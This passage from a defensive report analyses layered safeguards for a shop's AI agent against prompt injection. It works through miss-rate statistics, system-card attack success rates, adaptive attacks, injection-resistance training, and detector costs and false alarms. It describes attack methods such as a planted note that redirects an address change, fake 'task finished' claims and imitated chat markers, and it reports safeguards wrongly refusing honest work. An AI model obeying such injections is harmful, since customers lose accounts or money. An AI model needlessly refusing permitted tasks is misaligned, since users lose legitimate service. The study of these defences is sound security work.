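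Only the trust policy and the blocklist protect against the planted note. Without them, the attacker gets the account even though the fixed action list and the argument check work perfectly. Without the trust policy, the blocklist only delays the attack, since the attacker can wait out the seven days.

### Why the miss rates may not multiply

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, an illustrative figure because nobody has measured the shop's layers. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the same attacks defeat all three, the second and third layers add no protection and 10% of attacks get through.

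In general,

P(all miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

where M₁ means that the first layer misses the attack, and P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that the second layer misses an attack that the first has missed. A test of the second layer on its own measures only P(M₂), which can be much lower.

Even a small overlap makes a large difference. Suppose 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share. Each layer still misses 10% overall, and the layers fail independently on the other attacks. The share that gets through is

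0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08 / 0.98)³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2.05%, twenty times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 2.00%. The developers would do better to find the shared weakness than to add another layer.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. At 2.05%, 34 attempts are enough for a better-than-even chance.

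Published tests show that real attempts aren't independent either. The security firm Gray Swan ran repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and The Decoder reported the results in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table compares these and two later results with what we would expect if attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
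|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |

*Share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. The predictions apply the formula above to the rate for one attempt.*

The gap probably exists because some cases are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the weak cases but keep failing in the strong ones. This offers a company little reassurance, because its own agent may be one of the weak cases.

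### Failures with a common cause

A model can detect prompt injections that would succeed against it when it acts as the agent. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the checker that looks for injections in the agent's input. Without the checker, at least one of four standard attacks succeeded for 55% of the attackers' goals on AgentDojo. With it, none of the attacks succeeded, and the checker wrongly flagged only 0.56% of the harmless tool results.

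But those attacks contained instructions that didn't fit the user's task. The shop's note contains a plausible rule, and Torres and colleagues found that the same detection method missed nearly all politely worded false statements. Using a different model as the checker might not help much, because both models would judge the same plausible text and could make the same mistake.

Trust labels can also be a common cause of failure for safeguards that look separate on a diagram. Suppose a software fault marks every text in the label store as level 3. The trust policy would then permit the address change. A rule about where the new address came from and the warning that tells an employee a story came from a stranger would also fail, because they use the same labels. The seven-day rule would still work because it uses a time in the customer's account record.

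The shop's employees are another shared weakness. When the blocklist refuses a reset link, the case goes to an employee, and the same may happen when the trust check refuses the address change. One convincing story could defeat both layers if the same person handles both cases. The shop could require employees to call the phone number already on the account, since the attacker's email can't change that number.

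### Model training in the 2026 system cards

Developers also train models to resist injections, and they publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. Against agents using a graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

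The May card for Opus 4.8 covers an agent that uses a web browser. VentureBeat reports that when the model reasoned before acting, 31.5% of individual attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. So the safeguards let through about one in 60 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the earlier test with 200 attempts, attackers succeeded almost three quarters as often with safeguards as without them. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but safeguards that stop nearly all individual attempts may do far less against an attacker who can try 200 times.

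In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. Browser attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Other models did worse in that test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives rates of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the shop replaced Opus 5 with Luna, its agent could become far easier to manipulate, but the gate would still enforce the same rules.

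Attacks could also succeed against a defense that blocked every attempt in a test. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3% of all scenarios. By the same reasoning, 6,000 failed attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05% per attempt. At that upper limit, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. These limits assume random sampling, but attackers don't choose their methods at random. Willison (2026), commenting on a test in which 6,000 attempts failed, thinks the training makes attacks much harder. But he says those failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too, and he advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

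Developers are hard to compare because they don't all measure the same thing. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has a single section on prompt injection. The section covers only known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate.

### Training against a wider range of attacks

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can give misleading results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Their attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for the majority.

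*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that training can do better than that. The study began with the usual method, in which an attack model writes injections and developers train the agent on the ones that work. It compared two attack models, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 training tasks with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%.

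Training on PISmith's attacks, the larger collection, produced the weaker defence. The researchers tested each agent after reinforcement learning with three unfamiliar attacks. The most successful one worked on 47.5% of tasks against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 27.5% against the agent trained on the smaller collection. Training on PISmith's attacks also gave the worse result in two of the three other comparisons.

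He and colleagues think that the attack models kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both had incentives to vary their attacks, but these measured differences in the text and not in the trick. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards new tricks:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
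2. The software condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of strategies and updates it as training continues.
3. For each new injection, a second use of a language model produces a score E, from 0 to 1, for how fully the known strategies explain it. The attack model earns an extra reward of s × (1 − E), where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Rewording an old trick therefore earns almost nothing.
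4. The agent trains on the collected attacks. It learns to look for instructions in each tool result and to check that every planned tool call serves the user's request.

The researchers then attacked the agents with a search that rewrote each injection up to 248 times, using the results of earlier attempts.

| Model | Before this training | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
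| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Same as before, since OpenAI had already trained it on the instruction hierarchy | 10% |

*Share of 40 AgentDojo tasks on which the adaptive search succeeded, from He and colleagues.*

This is a large improvement, and the agents remained useful: Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks after the training, up from 62%. But 10% is only four tasks out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The attacker also ran on a small model, with four billion parameters, and its instructions weren't tailored to PIPETTE. He et al. accept that an attacker with a larger budget might achieve more. However, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that simple attacks had already worked on all 40 tasks against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so these were harder tests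 than average.

Training has a more basic limit for the shop, because the trained agent checks its actions against the user's request, and the user may be the attacker. Training should still reduce the number of harmful proposals that reach the gate, but the gate must be able to handle the rest.

### Testing layers together

Researchers have mostly compared individual defences. Syed and colleagues warn that results for defences at different layers aren't directly comparable, so a developer can't multiply success rates from several papers to estimate the layers' combined protection.

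Multiplying the defences' failure rates is risky even when they were measured on the same attacks, because the failures may overlap. He et al. ran the same fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B with several existing defences. On average, 33.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 3.3% with the detector PIGuard and 3.9% with MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and compares the tool calls. Each defence let through roughly a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, close to the illustrative figure of 10%. If the two failed independently, together they would let through about 0.4% of all attacks. If every attack that got past PIGuard also got past MELON, the figure would be 3.3%.

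The results for individual attacks narrow that range. PIGuard did worst against a set of injections called InjecAgent, letting 5.7% through, while MELON let through 1.2%. MELON did worst against text that imitates the markers separating messages in a chat, letting 6.0% through, while PIGuard let through 1.4%. If neither defence interferes with the other, the pair can let through no more of each attack than the better defence does alone. On average, at most 2.2% would then get through across all five attacks, but finding the exact figure would require testing the two defences together.

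FIDES comes closer to such a test. Its evaluation measured the separation of untrusted text with and without the policies, and the policies stopped the injections that the separation missed. PIPETTE also measured the parts of its training in sequence. Against the imitation chat markers, training with a simple reward for resisting the attack and completing the task cut the attack's success rate from 46% to 3.6%. Teaching the agent to make the two checks reduced it to 2.4%, and a reward for individual tokens reduced it to 1.4%. The last two parts stopped fewer attacks because fewer were left, but together they removed more than half of the remainder.

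Each of the shop's four layers can be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Because ordinary software makes the checks, the developers could record the model's proposals once and run them through all 16 combinations without paying for more model calls. That would be a good first test, although a live agent might try something else after a refusal. The developers should then test the gate with all four layers on against an attacker who knows about them and can adapt.

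### What the layers cost

Looking up an action and comparing two trust levels take almost no computing time and no tokens. Defences that call a model use more of both. Wang and colleagues found that some defences that check or control actions raised costs to as much as three times those of an unprotected agent. None of the eight defences they tested combined strong protection with high usefulness and low delay.

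In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the downsides of four defences against memory poisoning when nobody was attacking. He gave an agent five long conversations, cut to 150 messages each, and asked it 255 questions about them. He ran every version three times with the same model and memory system.

| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known injection phrases | 0% | Nothing |
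| Check of each message's source | 0% | Nothing |
| Model that looks for suspicious messages before storage | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 messages |
| Model that judges each memory after retrieval | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 retrieved memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | 9 messages and 1.3% of retrieved memories |

No defence made the agent detectably less accurate, but the study was small and could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the suspicious-message check, though Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking one message changes what the memory system extracts from later ones, and accuracy in a single conversation varied by up to nine points even when a defence blocked nothing.

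In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the check after retrieval. He then discovered that he had run the agent with this check on a different model. The change of model accounted for 2.9 points, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

The accuracy scores also don't reflect all the effects of the check after retrieval. The check withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. An annotator reviewed 50 of the withheld memories and found that the content justified withholding only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the agent missed a question it otherwise got right. The checking model saw each memory without the question or the original message, which probably made harmless fragments look suspicious. A missing memory might matter more to an agent deciding whether to refund a card than to one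 answering questions, which can often manage without it.

Checking sources blocked no honest work here because the conversations carried no record of where messages came from, so the software treated every message as the user's. A real trust policy can refuse a lot of honest work, as the FIDES results showed.

Wrongful refusals add up across layers. If three layers each refuse 2% of honest requests independently, the gate refuses 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If they all refuse the same requests, it refuses only 2%. Layers that fail in different ways therefore give better protection but also inconvenience more customers. Detectors can cause especially many wrongful refusals. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

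### Whether weak layers create false confidence

Wang and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security". Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 14 used automated searches to find effective attack text, yet developers still tested defences mainly against handwritten templates. A developer whose three defences all pass such tests might multiply their miss rates, which are underestimates, and conclude that the agent is safe enough to have more power.

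That mistake can outweigh the layer's benefit. Suppose the shop adds a detector that stops half of all attacks, and its managers feel safe enough to raise the refund limit from $100 to $1,000. If attackers always take the maximum, the expected loss becomes five times as large.

The detector itself does no such harm if it can only refuse. The danger is greater when developers let it replace another check. Suppose the trust policy keeps refusing honest requests, and the developers respond by accepting low-trust text whenever the detector finds nothing wrong. The last part of the gate's condition becomes

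t(c) ≥ r(a) or the detector finds no injection

The planted note is politely worded, so the detector would probably not flag it, and the gate would then permit the address change. If the developers added an "or", the trust policy would be no stronger than the detector.

A detector that misses many attacks can still alert the shop to an attacker who keeps trying. If it has a 50% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five. Repeated attempts therefore raise the shop's chance of noticing the attack as well as the attacker's chance of success, though this only helps the shop if somebody investigates the alarms. For a shop that receives 1,000 emails a day, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms a day, which is probably manageable. But the detector may miss the same kind of text every time, and then five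 attempts of that kind are no easier to catch than one.

Given this objection, the shop shouldn't loosen permissions because it has a weak layer, but it should keep the layer. It can set its limits as if the model's training and the detector had both failed, and still use both to reduce the number of attacks that reach those limits. With a $500 limit on each refund, ten fraudulent refunds cost at most $5,000, however the attackers obtained them. The harm from a stolen account has no such cap, so the shop has more reason to require confirmation from the old email address before changing it.
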